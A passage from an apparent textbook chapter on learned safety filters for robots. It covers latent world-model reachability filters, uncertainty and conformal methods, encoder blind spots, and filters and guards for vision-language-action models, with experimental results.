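$$z_t\sim\mathcal E(z_t\mid \hat z_t,o_t),\qquad \hat z_{t+1}\sim p(\hat z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)$$

The *encoder* $\mathcal E$ compresses the observation $o_t$ (camera images and the robot's joint readings) into a list of numbers $z_t$ called the latent. The *dynamics model* $p$ predicts the next latent from the current one and the action $a_t$. A hat marks a prediction, and $\sim$ means the output may be a random draw. Some encoders also use the previous prediction $\hat z_t$, which carries information from earlier images.

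The world model learns from recorded runs, 1,300 of them for the Skittles task. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of these runs, a person made it lift the bag without spilling in 150, and the lift spilled sweets on the table in the other 150. The latent had about 98,000 numbers in this task, where an existing vision network called DINOv2 encoded the images, and 544 in a simple simulated task.

A third network, the *failure classifier* $\ell(z)$, gives each latent a score that is negative if the image shows a failure and positive otherwise. The researchers labelled each Skittles image by hand as a failure or not. The filter learns what counts as a failure only from these labels, so no one has to define it with a formula.

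### Working backwards from the accident

The filter needs a second score, the *safety value* $V(z)$, which is negative if the robot will fail whatever it does next. It satisfies

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}V(\hat z')\Big\}$$

where $\hat z'$ is the latent that the model predicts after action $a$. The value of a state is the lower of two numbers, its own classifier score and the value of the best state that the robot can reach from it. This is the Hamilton–Jacobi reachability method from the section on predictive safety filters, with latents in place of positions and speeds.

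Suppose the classifier gives +1 to any picture without a spill and −1 to any picture with one. The robot has jerked the bag, and the sweets are sliding but still inside. The classifier gives this state +1, but every action leads to a spill, so its value is −1. One step earlier, the robot was holding the bag still. From there it can jerk the bag, which leads to a value of −1, or keep still, which leads to +1. The value assumes the robot makes the best choice, so the value of that earlier state is +1.

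With thousands of numbers in the latent, no computer can fill in a table of values. The researchers therefore train another network by reinforcement learning, entirely on the world model's predictions, so the training causes no further spills. To make the training settle on one answer, they use a slightly different equation:

$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}\mathbb E\big[V(\hat z')\big]\Big\}$$

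The symbol $\mathbb E$ denotes an average over the model's possible predictions, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. If $\gamma$ is too low, a spill that is already certain can look avoidable. In the example, a doomed state that is $n$ steps away from the spill gets the value $1-2\gamma^n$, and the spill looks avoidable when this value is positive. With $\gamma=0.9$, that happens at seven steps, or about half a second before the spill on a robot that acts 15 times a second. With $\gamma=0.9999$, it happens only at about 6,900 steps.

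When the robot runs, the filter predicts one step ahead and applies a simple rule:

$$a_t=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{task}}(z_t) & \text{if } V(\hat z_{t+1})>\epsilon\\[2pt] \pi_{\text{safe}}(z_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{task}}$ is the robot's ordinary controller, and $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is a policy that picks the action with the highest predicted value. The threshold $\epsilon$, which was 0.3 on the real arm, leaves a margin for error. Predicting one step is enough because $V$ already accounts for everything that could happen after that step.

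The predictive safety filter always keeps a verified backup plan, whereas the filter from Nakamura and colleagues has only a learned estimate that a safe continuation exists and a learned policy that should find it. They say the practical version lacks formal assurances because the world model, the classifier and the value network can each be wrong.

### Toppled blocks and spilled Skittles

The researchers first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. The filter saw only images and the car's heading. It wrongly rated 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Its safe policy kept the car safe in 240 of 250 runs, all of which started from states in which the car could still avoid the obstacle. A learned filter that knew the car's exact position kept it safe in 246.

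A simulated arm then had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and the blocks lay flat at step 28. Over 50 runs, the controller knocked over a red block in 36% without the filter and 20% with it, and successful lifts rose from 64% to 80%. A competing filter that estimated the probability of failure did worse. With a stricter threshold, it left the task unfinished in 70% of runs and still let blocks fall in 22%.

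For the Skittles test, the researchers trained a bad controller on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed, so the controller never saw sweets spill. When the bag was really open, the controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts, often most of the bag. With the filter it spilled in 4 of 15, and in three of those only a single sweet fell. With so few runs, the true spill rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%. The filter did not hinder a well-trained controller, which dropped one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it. It also let a human operator grip the bag by its open end and lift freely, but stopped the operator from jerking the closed end upwards.

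The filter was trained only on red Skittles bags on a wooden table. It still worked with green and purple bags and with a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer and feel more like paper. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the M&Ms bags as similar objects, while the dynamics model could not predict that they would behave differently.

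The filter's protection is also limited to failures that its classifier was trained to recognize, and each new type of failure requires training a new value network. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by letting the user supply a photograph of the situation to avoid, such as clutter swept into a particular corner of a table. The filter then keeps the robot's latent sufficiently different from that of the photograph. A later section covers constraints that people give in words.

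### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

The M&Ms failures show what can happen outside the training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a starker example, in which a simulated car can drive into a forbidden region that never appeared in the recordings. The world model has only learned to produce familiar scenes, so it predicts that a car entering the region will jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relies on this prediction lets the car drive in.

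Their filter, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar situations as failures. It trains several small networks, five for the robot arm, to predict the next latent. Each network $f_k$ outputs a bell curve instead of a single answer. The filter then measures how much the networks disagree:

$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}f_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(f_k)$$

$H$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out a prediction is, and $K$ is the number of networks. If all five networks give the same wide curve, the outcome is hard to predict but the networks agree about that, and $u$ is zero. If they give five narrow curves in different places, the combined curve is much wider than each single one, and $u$ is large. This usually means that the recordings contained little like the present situation. The filter lowers the classifier's score to match:

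$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon_u-u)\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Any state whose $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon_u$ counts as a failure, so the value network learns to steer away well before the robot reaches it.

The researchers set $\epsilon_u$ by conformal calibration, using only familiar recordings because unfamiliar situations are, by definition, missing from their data. For the simulated arm, the guarantee is that in at least 95% of familiar runs, no more than 5% of the steps exceed the threshold. This limits false refusals, but not how many dangerous situations the filter mistakes for familiar ones. In a car test whose recordings contained no failures, the calibrated filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states, but only 43% when the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3.

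In a simulated task, an arm had to pluck the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The researchers tested two controllers, one that had learned by reinforcement learning and a diffusion policy that had learned from 200 safe examples:

| Controller | Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
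| Reinforcement learning | Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Diffusion policy | None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| Diffusion policy | Original latent filter | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| Diffusion policy | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

The original filter made the diffusion policy slightly worse, because it overrated the safety of unfamiliar actions and sometimes chose them itself. UNISafe cut that policy's failures by about two thirds but left many runs unfinished. With the first controller, UNISafe overrode 38% of the actions, compared with 7% for the original filter.

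In a test with a real robot arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 recorded runs in which the tower had collapsed. It collapsed again in 82% of them with the original filter and in 8% with UNISafe. The blocks always started in roughly the same arrangement, and UNISafe could not reliably protect towers arranged in a completely different way. It can detect that such towers are unfamiliar, however, so the researchers added a halt rule. If even the safe policy's action would lead to an unfamiliar situation, the robot stops and asks for human help. In tests, the robot kept working when a block changed colour and halted when the scene looked very different.

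Actions can fail by chance even in familiar situations. An egg may slide off a spatula or flip over, depending on how much oil is on the metal. The safety value averages over such outcomes, so if four out of five predictions have a value of +0.5 and the fifth has −0.5, the average is +0.3 and a filter with a threshold of zero accepts the action. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, instead train the filter against an opponent network that learns to find the worst plausible outcome. Two calibrated limits keep the opponent's outcomes close to the world model's prediction and exclude unfamiliar states.

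In simulation, the researchers replayed 100 successful pouring motions, each under 20 combinations of weight, friction and bounciness. Without a filter, 10 of the motions avoided failure under all 20 combinations. The original latent filter raised that number to 11, and the new one raised it to 77. When the researchers removed the limit on unfamiliar states, the filter became so cautious that a robot with a learned controller never completed the task. On a real arm serving a fried egg from spatulas with three different surfaces, the new filter cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

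### A world model that is wrong without disagreement

UNISafe detects an error only if its networks disagree, but networks that learned from the same recordings can all make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026) built a simple test of this in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on 1,500 recorded drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery patch on which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. If the model predicts that the car will advance 5 cm on the patch, the car advances 7.5 cm.

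The original latent filter, which cannot adjust to errors, and UNISafe both let the car hit an obstacle. UNISafe's disagreement score barely changed when the car reached the patch and stayed below the alarm threshold until the collision. The researchers mapped the score across many positions and headings and found no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the patch. The networks had all learned the normal speed, so they made the same wrong prediction.

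A third filter, ACoFi, also failed. It adjusts its threshold by comparing the value network's output with the target the network learned to match. But the researchers had trained both on the same world model, and the two stayed consistent while the car went too fast. The score remained at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch.

Cao and Bansal measure the error directly. At every step, the world model has already predicted the present latent, $\hat z_t$, and the encoder now computes the latent $z_t$ from the new camera image. The difference between them is the prediction error:

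$$e_t=\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert_2$$

On the slippery patch this error rose sharply at once. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius, and assumes that the next latent could be anywhere within that radius of the prediction. It then searches this region for the latent with the lowest safety value:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{z}\,V(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert_2\le \min(q_{t+1},\,q_{\max})$$

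The filter accepts the proposed action if this worst case is above the threshold. Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.4, the threshold is 0.2, and the value falls by 0.3 for each unit of distance in the worst direction. With a radius of 0.5, the worst case is 0.25 and the filter accepts the action. If wrong predictions widen the radius to 1, the worst case is 0.1 and the safe policy takes over. In the car test, the wider margin made the filter intervene early enough to steer around the obstacle.

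The radius $q_{t+1}$ comes from adaptive conformal inference, the rule from the previous section that enlarges a margin after each miss. The cap $q_{\max}$ comes from ordinary conformal calibration on recorded runs. Without the cap, the search could reach latents that don't correspond to anything physical, and the filter would reject almost everything. At the start of a run, the filter has few errors to calibrate from, so it sets the radius to $q_{\max}$.

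### An arm, a vase and a tomato

In the next simulation, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 recorded runs, 1,286 of them failures, and a diffusion policy controlled the arm. Under ordinary conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures of the four, with a comparable success rate. The original latent filter typically intervened only when the vase had tilted too far to recover. The researchers could turn the worst-case latent back into a picture, and in one run the picture showed the vase falling over, although the ordinary prediction did not.

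Cao and Bansal then disturbed the world model in two ways. They changed its time step from 0.1 s to 0.05 or 0.2 s, and they fed it camera images up to four steps old. Their filter kept the highest success rate and had far fewer failures than the original filter or ACoFi. UNISafe had even fewer failures, but often because the arm got stuck. UNISafe kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar and handing control to the safe policy, which led to more unfamiliar situations. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished than before, partly because the diffusion policy was not trained to continue after an interruption. They consider an unfinished task less serious than a failure because it leaves the vase standing.

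In the hardware test, a robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. For each of three conditions, the researchers replayed 20 recorded throws that had missed and 20 that had succeeded. They did this with each of the four filters, for a total of 480 runs. A good filter should correct the misses without interfering with the successful throws.

| Condition | Result for recorded misses |
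|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | All four filters rescued a significant number |
| Sudden, forceful jerk of the dustpan | Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe rescued many, while the original filter and ACoFi rescued few |
| Camera images ten steps old | Cao and Bansal's filter rescued the most, and the next best rescued half as many |

At 15 steps a second, a ten-step delay lasts two thirds of a second. UNISafe probably did badly here because an old image still looks familiar. The stale map posed the same problem, but here a filter that compares predictions with later images can detect that something is wrong. The test could not show whether the arm would get stuck with UNISafe, as it had in simulation, because the arm replayed fixed commands.

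The search for the worst case makes each step slower, at 39.59 ms on a fast graphics processor compared with 17 to 18 ms for the other filters. This was fast enough for the arm's control cycle of about 67 ms, but a robot with a 33 ms cycle could not use the method on the same computer.

Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. They do prove a theorem, but it concerns prediction errors. With probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is at most

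$$\alpha+\alpha_{\text{traj}}+\frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\lambda$ controls how fast the radius adapts, and $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ are the error rates chosen when calibrating the cap. The hardware settings were 0.2 for $\alpha$, 0.05 for $\lambda$ and 0.25 for the other two. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, the theorem therefore says that with at least 75% probability, the error exceeds the radius on no more than 56% of the steps. Even this assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter starts making recovery movements that nobody recorded.

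The filter is also reactive, so it detects that the floor is slippery only after the car has started to slide. If the slippery patch were right beside the obstacle, the error would appear too late, as with the cart whose worn brakes were detected only when it was already braking fully.

### Hazards that the latent leaves out

All these filters take the latent as input, so they can use only the information the encoder keeps. The encoder may discard information about a hazard, because it is trained to make the next latent predictable and can do that well while dropping an object that hardly affects the prediction. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured how much this degrades the filters.

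If a safe situation and a dangerous one produce the same latent, any filter that reads the latent must give both the same verdict. A filter that has to catch nearly all hazards will then refuse the safe one too. To count such cases in recorded data, the researchers divide the latents and actions into groups of similar ones, called cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe cases that lie in a cell with at least one hazard:

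$$D_0=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge 1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

where cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe cases and $b_j$ hazards. Suppose one cell contains 50 safe cases and no hazards, a second contains 30 safe cases and 2 hazards, and a third contains 20 safe cases and 10 hazards. A filter that gives one verdict per cell can catch all 12 hazards only by refusing the second and third cells entirely. It then refuses 50 of the 100 safe cases, so the overlap is 50%. The proof for any set of cells is the same argument, and it shows that no filter of this kind can refuse fewer safe cases without missing a recorded hazard.

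A trained classifier uses the exact latent and can make finer distinctions inside a cell, so the overlap is not a strict limit for it. But it can't separate two situations with the same latent.

The researchers tested this with a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze. In each episode they put a block in a random place. The encoders received camera images and the ball's position and speed, but only the images showed the block. The filter checked five pushes at a time and braked the ball if it rejected them. A hazard was any set of five pushes that made the ball touch a wall or the block, either during the pushes or while it braked afterwards.

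They compared three filter designs. In the first, the filter uses the planner's latent, which the world model learned without safety labels. In the second, the safety labels also help train the world model, so the planner and the filter could share a latent that encodes safety information. In the third, the filter has its own encoder, trained only on safety labels, and the world model is unchanged. For every design, the researchers trained the same kind of small classifier and used conformal calibration to limit missed hazards to 2%.

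| Measure | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

All three filters met the 2% target across all hazards to within sampling error. But the filter on the planner's latent accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused, because its latent did not contain the block. Its overall rate was still low because most hazards involved the walls, which never move. As with the running children in the previous section, a good average hid a poor result for one group. The filter on the separate encoder accepted 2.9% of the block hazards and refused about half as many safe actions.

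To confirm the cause, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent refused both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted both in the other 116. The filter with the separate encoder judged both scenes correctly in 86% of the pairs, and the jointly trained filter in 10%.

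These differences also affected the ball's movement. The planner attempted 150 episodes with each filter. In 109 of them, the goal was on the same side of the block as the ball, so the ball could reach it.

| Filter | Reached the goal (of 109) | Stopped short without contact (of 109) | Hit a wall (of 150) | Hit the block (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
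| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| Exact state from the simulator | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

The ball reached as many goals with the separate encoder as with no filter, and almost as many as with a filter given the block's exact position. It also hit a wall in 6% of episodes, more often than with the other two learned filters, which avoided walls partly by stopping the ball. The 2% limit applies to each hazardous action, so the risk adds up over a trip, to 18% for ten independent hazards. The calibration data also came from random pushes, which differ from the pushes a planner would choose, and Mootz and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

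### Why the checker needs its own representation

The scene pairs show why improving the filter is not enough if it reads the planner's latent, because no classifier, value function or calibration can recover the block once the encoder has dropped it. The warning signals in the other filters have the same limitation. UNISafe's networks predict the next latent from the present one, so an object missing from both latents should not make their predictions disagree. Cao and Bansal compare a predicted latent with an observed one, and if both leave out the block, the error stays small until the ball hits it.

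A shared representation needs only one large network, and it lets the filter check the planner's predictions directly. Joint training, which seems a natural compromise, did little here, but Mootz and colleagues tried only one training run, one weighting of the safety labels, one maze and one world model. A heavier weighting might have kept the block in the representation. Their separate encoder was also a different kind of network, with a latent of 20 numbers instead of 192, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the separation, the training on safety labels or the network's design. An independent encoder that learned only to predict might drop the block too.

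The Skittles experiments suggest that safety labels are not always necessary. The filter used DINOv2, which had learned general visual features from a huge collection of images, and the controller processed the camera images separately. A general encoder like DINOv2 may retain information about objects that nobody thought to label. An encoder trained only on safety labels learns to represent blocks and walls but may discard information about a puddle if puddles were not among the labeled hazards. A robot that works in varied surroundings could use both kinds of encoder, along with a test for unfamiliar situations.

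Independence also helps when software changes. If a supplier retrains the planner's world model, the numbers in its latent change meaning, and engineers have to retrain every network that takes them as input. A filter with its own encoder doesn't use that latent, so it needs only a new threshold.

A second encoder that reads the same camera can recover only what the first one discarded. Both share the camera's blind spots and delays, so the checker also needs its own sensor, such as a laser scanner.

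## Robots driven by vision-language-action models

Keeping a checker separate from the controller is hardest with vision-language-action models, because the controller already computes much of what a checker needs. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) studies models that take an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and output ten actions at a time, enough for half a second of movement. The robot carries out the first five, then takes new images and computes the next ten.

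Each action typically consists of seven numbers, three for moving the gripper, three for turning it and one for opening or closing it. A chunk of ten actions is therefore seventy numbers, with no object labels. The filter has to determine that the robot may touch the bowl and the plate but not the wine bottle beside them, because a filter that blocked all contact would never let the robot pick up the bowl. It may also have to judge whether the instruction itself is safe, because a robot can start a fire without any forbidden contact by putting a fork in the microwave and turning the microwave on.

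The models do not reliably make these distinctions. Bolla ran $\pi_{0.5}$, a widely used model from the company Physical Intelligence, on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. It completed 88.0% of episodes, but only 70.5% were free of violations such as pushing an unrelated object more than 5 mm or tilting a carried one too far. *SafeStage* (2026) tested several models on hazards that arise before, during and after a task. In 23.9% of all runs, the robot completed the task but broke a safety requirement, for instance by pulling out an object that supported another. Adding a general safety reminder to the instruction helped only slightly.

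### Reading the target from the model's attention

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, take the missing information from inside the controller. A model like $\pi_{0.5}$ contains many *attention heads*, small units that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next calculation. For one head, the weights on the parts of the camera image form a map. The researchers recorded every head during four episodes and found that a few put most of their weight on the object the arm was about to approach. Their filter, called KNOWS, reads the best of these heads and works as follows:

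1. At the start, a segmentation network outlines every movable object, and the system uses depth measurements to enclose each one in an ellipsoid. Afterwards it updates only the ellipsoids' positions.
2. The filter adds up the attention that falls on each object over recent frames and divides it by the object's area in the image. A bottle with twice the attention of a mug but four times its area therefore scores half as much.
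3. If one object has a clear lead, the filter treats it as the target and the rest as obstacles. Without a clear lead, every object counts as an obstacle.
4. A control barrier function then finds the smallest change to the action that keeps the gripper clear of the obstacles. If no such change exists, the arm stops.

The safety margin between the gripper and an obstacle is

$$h=n\cdot d-r_{\text{gripper}}-r_{\text{obstacle}}$$

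where $n$ is a direction of length 1 pointing from the obstacle towards the gripper, $d$ is the displacement from the obstacle's centre to the gripper's, and the two lengths $r$ are how far each ellipsoid extends from its centre along $n$. If the gripper were a ball of radius 6 cm and the obstacle one of radius 4 cm, with centres 15 cm apart, the margin would be 5 cm. As in the cart example, the filter lets the arm use up only a fraction of the remaining margin in each step.

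Park and colleagues tested KNOWS with $\pi_{0.5}$ on SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO tasks with added obstacles. They also created a harder level in which the obstacle moves into the arm's way. They compared KNOWS with no filter and with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position only at the start. The table shows their results averaged over four groups of tasks.

| Obstacle | Filter | Completed the task | Collided | Completed without collision |
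|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still, close to the target | None | 55% | 88% | 12% |
| | Fixed at the start | 73% | 18% | 63% |
| | KNOWS | 68% | 24% | 60% |
| Still, in the arm's path | None | 58% | 77% | 20% |
| | Fixed at the start | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| | KNOWS | 71% | 31% | 54% |
| Moving | None | 69% | 76% | 21% |
| | Fixed at the start | 64% | 71% | 26% |
| | KNOWS | 69% | 27% | 56% |

With still obstacles, KNOWS did slightly worse than the fixed filter, which is a good result because the fixed filter had exact information that no real robot would have. With moving obstacles, KNOWS did far better. But the fixed filter did not re-identify the target or track the obstacle, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from attention and how much from tracking.

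*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter that tracks a hazard without using the controller's attention. A separate vision-language model identifies the hazard once, at the start, and the filter then follows it by measuring how points in the camera image shift. In one simulated test where the hazard slid 30 cm, $\pi_{0.5}$ disturbed it in 46% of episodes without a filter, 30% with a filter that kept using the hazard's starting position, and 23% to 25% with regular tracking. Any movement of the hazard by more than 1 mm counted as a collision, so these rates include very light touches.

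KNOWS adds 49.3 ms to each control step, just under the 50 ms available, on a workstation with two powerful graphics cards. Reading the attention takes 0.8 ms, and locating the objects takes most of the rest. Its filter protects against collisions by the gripper but not by the rest of the arm. Agarwal's filter also covers the wrist and forearm, which cut collisions with stationary hazards from 31.3% to 25.2%. On a small physical arm, the filter reduced episodes with contact from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11.

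### Constraints given as a sentence

KNOWS treats everything except the target as off limits, but a user may not mind the robot nudging a book as long as it avoids the wine bottle. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) lets the user give the constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". It extends the latent safety filter from the previous section, which estimates whether a safe continuation still exists after an action. The value network also receives the sentence, so it can score the same action in the same scene differently under different constraints.

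Part of $\pi_{0.5}$ encodes the images, the sentence and the joint readings as 968 lists of 2,048 numbers each, and the filter averages these into a single list. If the value network scores the proposed action too low, the filter samples many alternatives and, among those that score high enough, executes the one closest to the proposed action.

Training the value network requires labels showing which states are failures. The researchers computed these from exact distances in the simulator, after testing whether general vision-language models could supply them. They showed eleven models 250 images of failures and 250 images without failures. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56% of the failures and raised a false alarm on 5% of the other images. Two models labelled every image as safe.

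In two of the test tasks, the robot had to move a block or wipe a table while avoiding the named objects. Each filter ran in 50 simulated scenes:

| Task | Filter | Success | Collided with a named object | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block | None | 100% | 76% | – |
| | Sentence and camera images | 40% | 46% | 18% |
| | Constraint and exact positions | 60% | 46% | 9% |
| Wipe a table | None | 62% | 84% | – |
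| | Sentence and camera images | 6% | 72% | 13% |
| | Constraint and exact positions | 9% | 48% | 19% |

Success in the wiping task means the share of dirt removed. Using camera images, the filter prevented only 6 collisions in 50 episodes of this task, and the robot removed almost no dirt. Results were better for moving the block, but 46% of episodes had a collision even when the filter used exact positions, so poor vision cannot be the only problem.

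The filter responded to the sentence. In separate scenes with two objects, a controller drove the arm towards one of them. The arm touched that object in 74% of runs when the sentence did not mention it, and in 26% when the sentence said to avoid it. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, the figures were 60% and 52%, so the sentence made much less difference.

The filter worked best when the sentence specified what the robot should do. In a stacking task, the sentence named the next block, while the controller always reached for the nearest block, which was deliberately the wrong one at the start. Without the filter, the robot never followed the order. With the filter and three blocks, it grasped only correct blocks in 80% of episodes and completed the stack in 52%. With four blocks, it grasped only correct blocks in 64% of episodes and never completed the stack.

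None of these tests used a vision-language-action model as the controller; they used a hand-written program. Because the program followed a fixed plan, it often drove the arm straight back after the filter pushed the arm away from an obstacle, and the arm jittered in place. A learned controller might do better or worse.

A check takes about 43 ms if the filter hands control to its own safe policy, but about 220 ms if it searches for the safe action closest to the proposal. The results above come from the slower method, with the simulation paused during each check. The faster method had a similar collision rate to the slower one in both avoidance tasks, but completed 33% of three-block stacks instead of 52%.

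### Dangerous instructions and delayed hazards

A filter that checks movements cannot detect that a harmless-looking movement will turn on a microwave with a fork inside, or that a stove is still on ten minutes later. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard against such hazards. It is for robots whose language model plans in named steps, such as "pick up the knife" or "turn on the stove", so it checks those steps rather than chunks of movement.

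Before each step, the guard uses a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to list the visible objects and their properties, retrieve three similar cases from a memory of earlier situations, and write a short test in code. For the microwave, the test might check for a metal object inside. If the test detects a danger, the guard blocks the step.

The guard also checks the steps already taken. At the start of a task, it derives timing rules from the instruction. A rule can require one step before another, one step immediately after another, or one step within a set number of steps. Suppose the instruction is to turn on the stove and then slice an apple. The guard might add a rule that the robot must turn the stove off within two steps. If the robot picks up the knife and starts slicing the apple instead, the guard inserts "turn off the stove" and then lets the original plan continue.

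The researchers tested three planning agents, all based on GPT-4o, in a simulated home. Without a guard, the agents carried out 84% of hazardous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop. With the guard, they carried out 5%, and the guard gave a correct reason for refusing in 90% of cases. Success on harmless tasks fell from 96% to 89%. A competing guard that used a language model to judge whether each step was harmful blocked nearly as many hazardous instructions but cut success on harmless tasks to 24%.

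Delayed hazards were harder. The agents' plans followed the timing rules in 10% of long tasks without the guard and 37% with it, so even with the guard, nearly two thirds of the plans were unsafe or incomplete.

The paper reports that checking and executing a step takes 0.15 s with the guard and 0.13 s without it. The difference is so small that it probably covers only running the finished test, not the time Gemini needs to write it. The guard also adds its own tests to its memory whenever their code runs without an error, so it could save a wrong test and use it as an example for later cases.

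Applying such rules to a vision-language-action model requires predicting which event a chunk of seventy numbers will cause. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026) trained a network on demonstrations to estimate what a proposed chunk will change next, such as turning on a light. The robot uses these estimates to choose chunks that carry out a long instruction in the right order. A guard could use the same estimates to check timing rules, but the researchers used them for completing tasks and handled safety constraints separately.

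### How a correction can make the model fail

The Munich tests suggested that a learned policy performs poorly once a filter has pushed the arm off its path. Chunks make this worse because the model gets no information about a correction until the next chunk. Each action is a movement relative to the present position, so if a filter pushes the gripper 3 cm sideways at the second action, the gripper stays 3 cm off course for the rest of the chunk unless the filter moves it back. In Agarwal's tests with still hazards, the share of episodes in which the robot avoided the hazard but did not finish its task rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% with one.

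The Munich filter for learned policies avoids this by only slowing the arm along its path, which does not help if an obstacle blocks that path. A filter can instead replace an unsafe chunk with a different one from the same model, which is more likely to resemble the demonstrations. Bolla tested this with a perfect predictor, an exact copy of the simulator. If the first chunk would break a constraint, Bolla's filter simulates 15 others and executes the one with the fewest violations. If all of them are unsafe, it also tries lifting the arm.

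On LIBERO-10, this raised the share of safe episodes from 70.5% to 94.0% and lowered task success from 88% to 83%. However, in 44% of the decisions where the first chunk was unsafe, none of 64 sampled chunks was safe. Trying only the lifting movements, without comparing the model's other chunks, achieved most of the gain.

Bolla then replaced the simulator with learned predictors, which recognised dangerous scenes with a score of up to 0.864, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a network that never saw the proposed action scored just as well, so the score reflected how dangerous the scene was rather than which action was safe. When the networks ranked the chunks available at a single moment, they scored between 0.551 and 0.560. The training data contained few moments with both safe and unsafe chunks, so better data might improve the ranking. The result still casts doubt on any filter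 that uses a learned score to choose among similar actions, as the sentence-based filter does. The exact simulator is too slow to use instead, because it took 5 to 8 s when the first chunk was unsafe and the robot needs a decision every 0.25 s.

### Training the model to cope with a filter

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's training instead of the filter. Its method, InteR-VLA, adds demonstrations in which a person completes the task along different paths, so the training data covers many of the places where a filter might push the arm.

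They tested it with two models, $\pi_{0.5}$ and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, on a Franka arm. The two tasks were putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, each with an obstacle on the direct path. Every version learned from 200 demonstrations per task, 50 ordinary ones and 150 of the type in the table. The filter was a control barrier function that kept the gripper away from the obstacle. The table shows the share of 20 runs in which the robot completed the task without a collision.

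| Additional demonstrations | Filter | $\pi_{0.5}$, sponge | $\pi_{0.5}$, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle | Yes | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Paths around an obstacle | Yes | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Without the filter, the robot hit the obstacle in every run but often still finished the task. With $\pi_{0.5}$ and ordinary demonstrations, adding the filter prevented all collisions but cut task completion from 30% to 5% for the sponge and from 45% to 5% for the drawer. Using the varied demonstrations instead raised completion with the filter above the original 30% and 45%. They worked nearly as well as the demonstrations with obstacles, which is useful because engineers cannot set up every possible obstacle in advance.

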